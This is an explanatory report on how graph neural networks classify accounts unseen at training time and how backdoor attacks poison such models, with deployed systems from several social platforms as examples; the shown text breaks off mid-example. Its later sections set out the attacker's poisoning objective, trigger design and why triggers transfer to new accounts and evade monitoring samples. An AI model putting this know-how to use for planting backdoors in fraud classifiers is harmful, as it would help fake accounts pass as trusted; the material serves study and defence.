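# Inductive node classification and backdoor attacks on graph neural networks

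## How a graph neural network classifies an account it has never seen

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as accounts linked by friendship or papers linked by citation. For each item, it computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the attributes of the item and its neighbours. One common use is node classification, which means predicting a label for every item, such as whether an account is genuine or fake. Social networks keep growing, so a model trained on last month's accounts has to label accounts opened this morning. Researchers call this the inductive setting.

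The inductive setting also matters for security. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a planted pattern, called the trigger. On a social network, the trigger might be a few extra accounts linked to the one the attacker cares about. Because of the way a GNN labels new accounts, the trigger can work even on an account created after the tampering.

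### Graphs, features and message passing

A graph is a pair $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is a set of nodes and $E$ is a set of edges, each of which is a pair of nodes. *Machine Learning on Graphs*, a survey by Chami, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2022), regularly uses social networks as an example. Friendship is mutual and gives an undirected edge, while following someone gives a directed one. Nodes can also have features, which are attributes written as numbers, such as a user's age or an encoded version of a paper's text. Usually only a minority of nodes have labels, because labelling takes human effort, and the task is to predict the labels of the rest.

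A conventional classifier uses each account's features in isolation, while a GNN also uses the edges between accounts, through message passing. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' current representations into one and merges the result with its own. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design, does this by averaging the node together with its neighbours and then applying a simple non-linear function (Dai, Lin and colleagues, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, 2023). After one round, a node's representation depends on its neighbours, and after two rounds it also depends on their neighbours. In many graphs this helps because linked nodes tend to resemble each other, a tendency called homophily that social networks generally show.

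A toy model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose there is a single feature, a single round, and a single class of interest, "trusted". The model's score for that class is

$$\text{score} = \text{own value} + 2 \times \text{friends' mean} - 0.8,$$

and an account gets the label "trusted" if its score is above zero. A new account arrives with a feature value of 0.2 and three friends whose values average 0.2. Its score is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model does not label it trusted.

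The three constants in the formula (1, 2 and −0.8) are the model's weights. Training on older accounts fixed them, and they are the same for every account, so the model needs only a new account's feature value and list of friends to classify it. The friends count for twice as much as the account's own value, and a backdoor attack exploits this weighting when it plants a trigger.

### Test nodes inside and outside the training graph

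Let $V$ be the nodes of the training graph, $V_L \subseteq V$ the ones with known labels, and $V_T$ the test nodes, whose labels the model must predict. In the transductive setting the test nodes are part of the training graph:

$$V_T \subseteq V \setminus V_L .$$

Their features and links are available throughout training and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting they are absent altogether:

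$$V_T \cap V = \emptyset .$$

Dai and colleagues adopt the second condition and give the example of a social network that has to make predictions about newly enrolled users.

Inductive tests can also use whole new graphs instead of new nodes in an existing one. In *Neural Structured Prediction for Inductive Node Classification* (2022), the model learns a distribution over labels given features and edges, $p(\mathbf{y}_V \mid \mathbf{x}_V, E)$, from labelled training graphs, then applies it to test graphs that have only features and edges. This setup assumes that the new graph has the same kinds of features and the same possible labels as the training graphs. *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and calls the result the fully-inductive setup. Its model, GraphAny, uses a closed formula to fit several simple linear models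 to whatever labelled nodes the new graph has, then blends their results with weights learned in earlier training. After training on one small graph with 120 labelled nodes, it averaged 67.26% accuracy on 30 others. A social platform rarely needs the fully-inductive setup, because its features and labels mostly stay the same as accounts come and go.

Chami and colleagues call the distinction between transductive and inductive settings "at best an incomplete lens", citing theoretical results which show that models once thought to suit only one setting can be used in both. For example, the GCN was designed for the transductive setting, and its exact algorithm needs the whole graph during training, but a slight variant can handle new nodes. The labels "transductive" and "inductive" therefore often describe an experiment better than they describe a model. The distinction still matters to an attacker,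 because it determines whether the eventual target is available to study during the poisoning.

Experiments also differ in how strictly they keep future nodes out of training. *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (2026) uses a strict protocol. About 10% of the nodes form the initial training graph, and 2% are used for validation. The GNN trains on the initial graph and then stays frozen while the remaining nodes arrive one at a time, each with only the links that exist at that moment. Papers in ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, arrive in order of publication year, while nodes in datasets without dates arrive in random order. This is much closer to how accounts join a real platform than the more common practice of hiding a random fifth of the nodes and revealing them all at once.

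### The trouble with one vector per node

Before GNNs became common, a popular way to represent the nodes of a network was to give each one its own vector. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) learns these vectors from short random walks. Each walk follows edges from node to node, producing a sequence that DeepWalk treats much as a language model treats a sentence. Nodes that often appear near each other in the walks get similar vectors. An ordinary classifier can then predict labels from the vectors.

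The result of the training is a lookup table with one row per node. A million accounts with 128 numbers each make 128 million adjustable numbers, and every one of them belongs to a particular account. The account that opens tomorrow has no row. To give it one, somebody must run new walks around it and do more training, which is what the online version of DeepWalk does, as *Meta-Inductive Node Classification across Graphs* (2021) notes. (So it is too strong to say that DeepWalk cannot handle newcomers. It handles them at a price.)

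The price includes more than computing time. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, point out a subtler problem. Write the table as a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ with one row per node. Training in effect pushes the products $\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Z}^\top$ towards a matrix of random-walk statistics. Now rotate every vector by the same rotation $\mathbf{Q}$. Because $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}$ is the identity,

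$$\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Z}^\top = \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Z}^\top ,$$

and the rotated table is exactly as good as the original. Training has no reason to prefer one orientation over another. The classifier on top does, though: if it has learned that a large first coordinate goes with fake accounts, a rotation turns its rule into nonsense. Two tables from two separate graphs will have unrelated orientations. Within one growing graph, new nodes with few links to old ones can drift out of line with the rest, and retraining all the vectors can make the drift worse.

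Freezing the old vectors while fitting the new ones reduces this drift, as does restricting the walks' context to old nodes. A GNN avoids the problem because it doesn't store a learned vector for each node.

### GraphSAGE, step by step

GraphSAGE, short for "sample and aggregate", made this practical on large graphs. Hamilton and colleagues introduced it in the same 2017 paper. The vector $\mathbf{h}_v^k$ is the representation of node $v$ after round $k$, starting from $\mathbf{h}_v^0 = \mathbf{x}_v$, the node's raw features. Each round goes as follows.

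1. *Sample.* Draw a fixed number of $v$'s neighbours uniformly at random. Some accounts have thousands of friends, and the cap keeps the cost of each prediction predictable. If an account has fewer friends than the sample size, the algorithm draws with replacement, so an account with three friends fills ten places by repeating them.
2. *Aggregate.* Combine the sampled neighbours' representations from the previous round into a single vector,
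$$\mathbf{h}_{N(v)}^k = \text{AGGREGATE}_k\big(\{\mathbf{h}_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\big).$$
The simplest aggregator is the mean. Another passes each neighbour through a small neural network and keeps the largest value in every position (max-pooling).
3. *Concatenate.* Put the node's own previous vector and the aggregated one side by side, without mixing them.
4. *Transform.* Multiply the result by a weight matrix and apply a non-linear function $\sigma$, which in the 2017 tests replaced negative numbers with zero:
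$$\mathbf{h}_v^k = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^k \cdot \text{CONCAT}(\mathbf{h}_v^{k-1}, \mathbf{h}_{N(v)}^k)\big).$$
Then scale the vector to length one.
5. *Repeat* for $K$ rounds. The last vector goes to the classifier.

The toy model above is a simplified version of one round. It concatenates an account's own value with the mean of its friends' values, applies weights of 1 and 2, and subtracts a constant. Concatenation allows the two weights to differ. The GCN-style variant averages the node with its neighbours before applying any weights, so it cannot weight the two separately.

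The 2017 tests used $K = 2$ and sample sizes of 25 and 10, so a prediction for one node drew on 10 of its direct neighbours and 25 neighbours of each, which is at most 250 nodes two steps away. Going from one round to two improved accuracy by around 10–15% on average. Further rounds added 0–5% and multiplied the running time by 10 to 100, which is why two-layer models are so common.

Training adjusts the matrices $\mathbf{W}^k$ and any parameters inside the aggregators. It can use labels, penalising the model for wrong predictions on the labelled nodes, or it can work without them, rewarding similar representations for nodes that occur close together on short random walks and dissimilar ones for random pairs. The second objective is close to DeepWalk's, but DeepWalk adjusts the vectors themselves, while GraphSAGE adjusts the shared functions that compute them. When a new account appears,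 the platform runs the five steps with the existing weights, without further training.

Although GraphSAGE works from node features, it can also capture how a node's neighbours connect to one another. Hamilton and colleagues proved that if every node has sufficiently distinct features, some setting of the weights lets GraphSAGE approximate, after four rounds and to any precision, the proportion of closed triangles around each node. The connections within a small cluster of accounts can therefore, at least in principle, affect the prediction for the account next to it, though the proof leaves open whether training finds such weights.

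### What the 2017 tests found

Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on new nodes from three datasets. The first was 302,424 biology papers from 2000 to 2005. They trained the model on the papers up to 2004 and predicted the field of each 2005 paper. The second was 232,965 Reddit posts from September 2014, with two posts linked if the same user had commented on both. They trained on posts from the first 20 days and predicted which community each later post belonged to. The third was a set of protein interaction graphs, each from a different human tissue. They trained on 20 of these graphs and predicted the functions of proteins in two graphs that the model had never processed.

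The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which balances missed labels against false ones. For papers and posts, which have one label each, this equals accuracy.

| Method | Papers | Reddit posts | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features only | 0.575 | 0.585 | 0.422 |
| DeepWalk only | 0.565 | 0.324 | – |
| DeepWalk plus features | 0.701 | 0.691 | – |
| GraphSAGE-mean, trained without labels | 0.778 | 0.897 | 0.486 |
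| GraphSAGE-mean, trained with labels | 0.820 | 0.950 | 0.598 |

On Reddit, supervised GraphSAGE with the mean aggregator scored 0.950, against 0.691 for DeepWalk plus features and 0.585 for the features alone. Part of that lead comes from training end to end on labels, which DeepWalk does not do. GraphSAGE trained without labels is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.897, still about 0.2 above DeepWalk plus features. DeepWalk was also 100 to 500 times slower at test time, because it had to run new walks and new training for the unseen posts.

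DeepWalk's score of 0.324 on Reddit looks very poor, and the rotation problem probably explains much of it. In the Reddit test set, only 73% of links lead back to training posts, whereas 96% of the 2005 papers' links lead back to the training years. A smaller share of links therefore kept the new Reddit vectors aligned with the old ones. Careless handling doesn't explain the score, since "Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs" froze the old vectors and reported the better of two variants. It also reports that DeepWalk does far better in the transductive setting, and that it could sometimes match unsupervised GraphSAGE when given more than 1,000 times the prediction time of the other methods.

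The protein results are more modest. Random guessing scored 0.396 and the best variant of GraphSAGE scored 0.612. The features held little information, and 42% of the proteins had only zeros for features. The model therefore had to rely almost entirely on each protein's neighbourhood.

The model had not seen the Reddit posts before, but they were not newly posted. Their features included the average content of all their comments, their vote score and their number of comments, and the average post had 492 links. None of this exists in the first minute after posting. Engineers call this lack of data a cold start, and a social media account in its first hour, with a bare profile and three friends, has the same problem. The 0.950 is weak evidence of how well the model would classify such an account.

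These numbers are now dated, but the design is still in use. Large platforms later built industrial systems on it, and *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods and Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains its GNNs with neighbourhood sampling, following Hamilton and colleagues.

### The anatomy of a backdoor attack

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards assigned any patched image to it. On a graph, the attacker uses a trigger $g$ instead of a patch. The trigger is usually a few extra nodes with their own features and links, but it can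 also be a change to a node's features. The attack has three phases.

*Poisoning* happens before the platform trains its model. The attacker picks some nodes of the training graph, the poisoned nodes $V_P$, attaches a trigger to each, and gives them the label he wants, the target class $y_t$. Dai and colleagues argue that an attacker could do this on a social network, because labels for malicious users often come from other users' reports, and a trigger can consist of fake accounts. They assume the attacker has the training data, does not know the design of the platform's model, and can alter only a limited number of nodes.

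*Training* is the platform's own work, and nothing about it is unusual. Engineers fit the GNN to the data they have, which now amounts to solving

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(G_i, g)), y_t\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN with weights $\theta$, $G_i$ is the neighbourhood from which it computes the prediction for node $v_i$, $a(G_i, g)$ is that neighbourhood with the trigger attached, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary nodes. The second pushes it to predict $y_t$ whenever the trigger is present, since the trigger is the only thing the poisoned nodes reliably share. The engineers see both as a single sum over labelled accounts.

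*Activation* happens after deployment, when the attacker attaches the trigger to another node and the model assigns that node to the target class. In the inductive setting, GraphSAGE classifies new nodes without retraining by applying the same learned weights to each one. Those weights also store what the model learned about the trigger, so the backdoor works even if that node joined long after training ended.

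Researchers evaluate such attacks by attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test nodes without triggers. A successful backdoor has a high ASR and keeps clean accuracy about where it would have been without the attack, because a visible drop would lead engineers to look for the cause. Both metrics are also standard well outside node classification. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines them for images, and *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) uses them for large pre-trained models that serve many graphs.

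To test the attack in the inductive setting, Dai and colleagues remove a random 20% of the nodes before any poisoning, so the attacker works only with the remaining 80%. They later attach triggers to half of the removed nodes to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and leave the other half clean to measure clean accuracy.

An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline. The survey of image attacks counts every triggered input that ends up in the target class, while the paper on graph foundation models counts those *misclassified* into it, so the two definitions can give different rates. Suppose the target class is "trusted" and 40% of the triggered accounts would have received that label without the trigger. Under the first definition, an attack that has no effect would still have an ASR of 40%.

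In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the input at test time until the model gets it wrong. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data, so the attacker needs more access at the outset. But each new target then takes less work. Many evasion attacks on graphs must search for the links to add or remove separately for each target, and on a graph of $N$ nodes that search can grow with $N^2$. Once a backdoor is in place, the attacker can use a ready-made trigger on the next target or produce one on the spot with a small generator network.

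A backdoor attack and an attack on an unpoisoned model can look identical on the graph, since in both cases a few strange accounts are connected to a target and its label changes. Any GNN uses a node's neighbours to classify it, so the right neighbours can change its label even if nobody has poisoned the model. To tell the two attacks apart, an experimenter can attach the same triggers to the same nodes and run a second GNN trained on clean data. If the labels change there too, the poisoning did not cause the change.

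## What deployed social networks and recommenders do with new nodes

The backdoor attack described above assumes that a platform applies already-trained weights to accounts that joined after training. Several large platforms have published papers about their GNNs, and their practices vary. Some systems compute a new account's representation entirely from its features and links, as GraphSAGE does. Others also learn a separate vector for every user, which a new account doesn't get until the next training run.

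Papers by platform operators are good evidence on how large the graphs are, how often engineers recompute the representations and what happens to users with few links, because the engineers measure these things in their work. They are weaker evidence on fake accounts, because most of the published systems recommend friends, posts or products, and platforms presumably prefer not to tell spammers how their filters work.

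### Training on a part of Pinterest

*Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) described PinSage, a GNN that recommended images on Pinterest. Users of the site save images, called pins, to themed collections, called boards. The graph had 2 billion pins, 1 billion boards and 18 billion links between pins and the boards they were on. The engineers trained the model on a random 20% of the boards and all the pins on them, then used it to compute representations for all 2 billion pins. Ying and colleagues reported that training on part of the graph saved a great deal of time and had a negligible effect on the results.

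PinSage follows GraphSAGE closely except in how it picks neighbours. It runs short random walks from the pin, keeps the nodes that the walks visit most often, and weights each one in the average by its share of the visits. GraphSAGE instead samples neighbours uniformly at random.

The test was easier than the 20% figure suggests. A pin was on nine boards on average, so a fifth of the boards probably contained well over a fifth of the pins. New pins are also easy to handle because each comes with an image and some text, which PinSage received as 4,096 and 256 numbers respectively, so even a pin on a single board has a detailed description.

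### LinkedIn's artificial links

*LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the GNNs that LinkedIn was running on a graph of up to a hundred billion nodes, including members, posts, jobs and companies. The part of the model that computes representations follows GraphSAGE, which the engineers chose partly because it is inductive.

When a LinkedIn member publishes a post or interacts with one, the event starts a small job that collects the necessary features, runs the trained model and stores the result, so a new post can be represented without waiting for a nightly batch job. Engineers call this near-line inference, meaning it runs soon after the event but not while a user waits for a page to load. At the time of the paper, near-line inference could only use neighbours up to two steps away.

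Fast computation helps little when a member has hardly any neighbours, so LinkedIn adds artificial links. The algorithm takes the 30% of nodes with the fewest outgoing links and the 10% with the most, then compares their content. It compares members using a language model's representation of their profiles, and posts using their text and images. It then links each poorly connected node to the well-connected nodes most similar to it. About 50 such links per node worked best, so a member with three real connections could end up with 53 neighbours.

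Borisyuk and colleagues measured the benefit by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In LinkedIn's main feed, where a positive example is a post that the member engaged with, the artificial links raised AUC by 0.5%. In advertising, member representations from a GNN trained on the advertising graph alone improved the AUC of LinkedIn's click prediction by 0.17%. With artificial links, the improvement was 0.28%, almost the same as the 0.29% from adding billions of real links from other parts of the site.

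These gains are small and averaged over all members. LinkedIn's cold-start problem covers long-standing members who rarely visit as well as new ones. A new member with an empty profile is a harder case, because the algorithm has no text to compare.

### One vector per user, again

LinkedIn's engineers gave every node in the feed model an ID embedding, a vector that belongs to that node alone and is trained along with the model's other weights. This raised validation AUC by 15.3%, compared with 3.2% from sampling 200 neighbours instead of 20.

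An ID embedding is a row in a lookup table, as in DeepWalk, but the GNN takes it as an input and passes messages over it. It lets the model learn things about a node that aren't in its features. It also makes the model partly transductive, because a node absent from training has no trained row.

VK, a Russian social network, has published the clearest figures on this trade-off. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a GNN trained on 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. VK's profiles hold little useful information, and the model uses only gender, age and number of friends from them. A full table of ID embeddings would have taken more than 200 GB, so the engineers compressed it by hashing. Three hash functions each map a user's ID to a row in a shared table of about 2.1 million rows, and the model combines the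 three rows into one vector. Two users almost never share all three rows, though they often share one.

The engineers then varied only the model's input. The AUC here measures how well the model ranks suggestions a user accepted above those the user ignored or hid.

| Input to the GNN | Size of ID table | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three features only | – | 0.5244 |
| Hashed IDs only | 2 GB | 0.5997 |
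| Features plus a full row per user | 203 GB | 0.6246 |
| Features plus hashed IDs | 2 GB | 0.6278 |

All the scores are low in absolute terms, probably because an earlier stage has already removed the implausible candidates, but the differences between them are large. Without IDs, the GNN does worse than VK's previous ranker, which scored 0.5572, and its lead over random guessing is less than a fifth of the full model's. The full model was good enough to deploy. In a two-week trial on live traffic, friend additions from recommendations rose by 16%.

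VK's model is not trained on a user who joined after the graph snapshot until the next retraining. The hash functions still return three rows for that user, but those rows were trained on other users, about 280 per row on average. Utushkin and colleagues therefore treat the features-only score of 0.5244 as a guide to how the GNN performs on newcomers. That score may be too high, because most users in the test presumably had friends whose features the model could aggregate, and a newcomer who is missing from the graph has none. Until retraining, VK relies on the earlier stage of its recommender to serve these users.

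VK's message passing would work on a new user as well as GraphSAGE's does. The trouble comes from the IDs that VK's engineers use as inputs because the alternatives are so poor. Pinterest could do without IDs because a pin has an image and text. On a social network whose profiles contain little information, an operator who wants accurate recommendations has a strong reason to use IDs, even though they make the system less inductive.

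### How long a newcomer waits

Even a fully inductive model has to run before a new user has a representation. At VK, computing representations for all 194 million users takes 6.57 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and training takes 63 hours. VK recomputes the representations of a large set of active users on a fixed schedule and stores them for the recommender to look up. One new friendship can change the representations of many nearby users in the graph, but VK's engineers don't try to track those changes as they happen. They argue that friendships change slowly enough that somewhat outdated representations are acceptable.

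Snap, the company behind Snapchat, updates on a similar schedule. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GiGL*, describe software that trains and runs GNNs on a graph of about 900 million nodes and 16.8 billion links. Snap first used it to launch a GraphSAGE model, trained without labels, that produced new representations of all users every day. The whole process now takes 11 hours and 24 minutes on the full graph, including about four hours of training. Daily updates are common enough elsewhere that Chen, Vasiloudis and colleagues (2025), in *DEAL*, built a system for applying a trained inductive GNN to every node of a graph at once. When they measured the usual process, preparing the graph before the GNN ran took 86% of the time.

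A newcomer on these platforms therefore faces up to two delays. The first lasts until the next refresh, when the system computes a representation from the account's features and current links. LinkedIn's near-line jobs shorten this delay, and a daily schedule limits it to about a day. The second lasts until the next retraining and matters mainly if the model uses ID embeddings. Utushkin and colleagues write, "The retraining cadence sets the size of the cold window." They say VK's engineers periodically retrain from scratch, but not how often.

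Snap's choice of links also affects newcomers. Its first graph linked users who were friends, but the engineers later replaced it with one that links only users who have recently interacted. Several measures of friend-making rose by 5.8% to 10.8%, and the new graph was sparser and took less computation to process. However, an account that has friends but no conversations can end up with no neighbours in this graph, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues recommend falling back on weaker links for users with too few strong ones.

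Timing also matters within the training data. Suppose VK suggested Boris to Anna in March and she accepted. If the model trains on that example with a graph from the following December, the graph already contains the friendship it is supposed to predict. VK's sampler avoids this by using only links that were at least 30 minutes old when the suggestion was made. When the engineers turned this rule off, AUC on later data dropped from 0.6278 to 0.5907 because the model had learned to rely on links that don't exist yet when it makes a real prediction. An academic test that leaves future links in the training graph can have the same problem.

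### Systems that classify accounts

Deployed systems that detect abusive accounts or content are closer to the problem of fake accounts than the ranking systems above. The two best-documented ones use the graph but not a GNN.

The older of the two comes from Google, where Halcrow, Moşoi and colleagues (2020), in *Grale*, built a system for finding abuse on YouTube. Grale doesn't start from an existing social graph. It trains a model to judge, from the features of two items, whether both are likely to be abusive, and draws a link between them if the score is high enough. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of items would take far too long, so Grale only compares items that a set of hash functions puts in the same small group. It then spreads known labels along the links. In the simplest version, which the engineers used for one of their tests, an item's score is the weight of its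 strongest link to an item already known to be abusive:

$$\text{score}(v) = \max_{u \in S} w_{uv},$$

where $S$ is the set of known abusive items and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the link between $u$ and $v$.

Grale is inductive in a practical sense, because a new item needs only features to get links, and a newly discovered abuser raises the scores of everything linked to it without retraining. Halcrow and colleagues also tested it as a platform would use it, training on older data and evaluating on newer data. In a sample of abusive YouTube items, Grale found 47% on top of the 53% that content classifiers and simple rules had caught, which increased detections by 89%.

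However, only 25.8% of the items that Grale caught were new, compared with 71.6% of those that the content classifiers caught. Part of the gap arises because the content classifiers checked each item first. Even so, on YouTube the graph mostly found older items that the first checks had missed. It also could not help with the 52% of abusive items that had no links in Grale's graph.

Facebook's system is closer to this report's running example. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that had been labelling Facebook accounts for more than two years. For each account, it samples neighbours such as friends, groups, devices and internet addresses up to two steps away, with at most 50 for any one feature. It then computes statistics about them, such as the average age of an account's friends. More than 20,000 of these statistics go into a neural network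 and then a set of decision trees, which classifies the account. Unlike GraphSAGE, which learns how to combine neighbours, the system uses statistics that Facebook's engineers chose in advance.

The classifier does not use an account's own features, which is equivalent to giving the account's own value a weight of zero in the toy model from the previous section. The engineers had found that such features dominated the model's predictions. One experimental spam detector, for example, flagged almost everyone who posted a web link. An account's owner can also change these features easily, but has less control over the behaviour of all the account's friends.

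Like GraphSAGE, Facebook's classifier can score an account that didn't exist during training. User activity triggers each check, and the minimum wait before the next one grows as the account spends more time active on the platform, so new accounts are checked most often. On accounts that had already passed the earlier filters, the system reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.81 for a model that used only an account's own behaviour. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, it found half of the abusive ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that it reduced the share of abusive accounts on Facebook from 5.2% to 3.8%.

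Most fake accounts never reached Facebook's graph-based system. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, hand-written rules and other machine-learning models try to block fake accounts before they are created or become active, and the graph-based system handles those that go live. Xu and colleagues report in their conference slides that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. Other tools therefore largely handled accounts that had no friends yet. Facebook also had a method based on sequences of interactions, which *TIES* (2020) describes, but it too requires some prior activity from the account.

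In 2021 Facebook's engineers were still experimenting with GNNs for this purpose. They had seen signs of better accuracy, but the GNNs needed much more computation. Snap has since brought GNNs into account classification indirectly, by giving other models the representations that its friend recommender has already computed as extra features. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report that this improved two measures of bad-actor detection by 25.9% and 27.1%, and three measures for violations of community guidelines by 6.9% to 36%. They don't say what the measures are, so the size of the gains is hard to interpret. Snap's GNN is trained to predict friendships, and a separate model trained on other labels identifies bad actors, whereas academic experiments on node classification usually train one GNN for the whole task.

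### An offline test on new shopping sessions

Operators rarely publish separate scores for nodes that were missing from training. *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores, but from an offline test rather than a deployed system. The test used two weeks of server logs from a mid-sized online shop, with about 80,000 real browsing sessions. Each session is a node linked to the pages it visited. A two-layer GraphSAGE model had to identify the sessions that came from bots, about 5% of the total. The labels are partly synthetic because the researchers ran their own scripts to add bots to the real ones caught by trap pages.

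Every session is new, so a detector like this one has to be inductive. The researchers trained the model on the first week and applied it unchanged to the second.

| Test sessions | GraphSAGE (AUC) | Session features only (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.9705 | 0.910 |
| Second week | 0.963 | 0.850 |
| Second week, visiting only unseen pages | 0.889 | 0.721 |

The drop from one week to the next is very small, even though 19.2% of the second week's pages had not appeared in the first. The third row covers 1,428 sessions that linked only to pages missing from the training graph. GraphSAGE's performance dropped much more on these sessions, but it was far better than that of the model without a graph, because an unseen page still has features, including its category and popularity, and may have links to other sessions.

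These results support the view that GraphSAGE can handle new nodes, with some reservations. The paper gives 0.9705 once as a test score and once as an "in-sample" score, so the comparison's baseline is uncertain. If the researchers' scripts ran in both weeks, the second week's bots would also have been easier to recognise than a genuinely new attack. Zhao, Xue and colleagues also found that the model needed about three page visits to aggregate before it became reliable, and that with fewer the graph gave little advantage.

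The choice of links mattered here too. Keeping links through files that nearly every session loads, such as style sheets, lowered the average AUC to 0.876, below the 0.910 of the model without a graph.

### Poisoning is missing from the tests

None of these operators reports an experiment with poisoned training data, but Xu and colleagues at Facebook do discuss the danger. They argue that because their training labels cover less than 2% of accounts, an attacker would need thousands of accounts to get some of them into the training data, and rules or human reviewers would easily spot an attack of that size. The attacker would also have to give those accounts very specific neighbourhood statistics, which they say is difficult. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many poisoned nodes a backdoor needs and how visible those nodes are, which only controlled experiments can establish.

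Facebook's production statistics don't rule out a backdoor either. Over a month of monitoring, the classifier's precision stayed above 97% and its effect on the number of abusive accounts held steady, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that attackers had not adapted. This is useful evidence against widespread evasion, but a backdoor is designed to leave performance on ordinary accounts unchanged. Facebook's reviewers checked a random sample of 20,000 accounts a day, so if a backdoor protected 1,000 accounts out of two billion, one of them would appear in the sample about once every hundred days.

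The bot study comes closest to testing against an adversary. It changed the links of bot sessions to imitate bots that visit popular pages as camouflage or avoid suspicious ones. With two changed links per session, AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.958. But the study made these changes after training, so the result is about evasion.

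## What theory says about attacks on nodes unknown at training time

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the accounts to poison and designs the trigger before the platform's engineers train the model, so the attacker has to anticipate the result of a training run they don't control. If the account they want to relabel hasn't joined yet, they have to anticipate that account too.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

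Dai and colleagues write the attacker's choices as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{V_P,\,g}\ \sum_{v_i \in V_U} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, V_P, g).$$

The second line is the platform's ordinary training on the poisoned graph, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the two-part sum given earlier over labelled and poisoned nodes. In the first line, the attacker chooses poisoned nodes $V_P$ and triggers $g_i$ to make the resulting model give triggered nodes the target class $y_t$. The trigger has an index because it can differ from node to node. Budgets limit the number of poisoned nodes and the size of each trigger.

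The nesting makes the problem hard because any change to a trigger changes the weights $\theta^*$, and finding the new weights takes another training run. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) note in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that two-level problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. No known method therefore solves every case efficiently, so attackers use approximations. Dai and colleagues, for instance, alternate between training a surrogate model for a few steps and adjusting the triggers against it.

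The inductive setting changes the set $V_U$ in the first line. In the transductive setting, $V_U$ can simply be the targets, because they are already in the graph. When the targets are future accounts, Dai and colleagues use the unlabelled nodes of the training graph instead, $V_U = V \setminus V_L$. What the attacker really wants is a low expected loss on newcomers,

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \,\sim\, \text{newcomers}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(a(G_v, g_v)),\, y_t)\big],$$

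and the average over the stand-ins is an estimate of it. A trigger that works only because of some quirk in one account's neighbourhood adds little to a sum over thousands of accounts, so the optimisation favours triggers that work broadly.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the new nodes. In Dai and colleagues' experiments they resemble each other closely, because the targets are a random sample of the same graph. A social network account less than an hour old, with a bare profile and three friends, looks much less like a typical stand-in.

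There is also a more mathematical reason to expect triggers to transfer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, take a finished GCN, leave its weights alone and design the features of one planted neighbour. (Nobody poisons the training data, so despite the title this is an attack on a clean model.) If they ignore the GCN's non-linear function, the planted neighbour $u$ changes the gap between the target class $t$ and another class $c$, at any node $v$, by

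$$s_{vu}\; \mathbf{x}_u \cdot (\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_c).$$

$\mathbf{x}_u$ holds the planted neighbour's features, and $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{w}_c$ come from the model's weights. Only the positive number $s_{vu}$ depends on the target, so the best features are the same for every target, including one that doesn't exist yet. The approximation seems good enough in practice, since Chen and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% on four datasets with a single planted node.

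The target still matters through $s_{vu}$, which measures how much of the planted neighbour's signal reaches it. $s_{vu}$ depends largely on how many other neighbours the target has.

### One planted friend among three, or among ninety-nine

Return to the new account with a feature value of 0.2 and three friends whose values average 0.2. Its score for "trusted" was −0.2, just short of the label. Now suppose that poisoned training has taught the model to respond to a pattern that genuine accounts lack:

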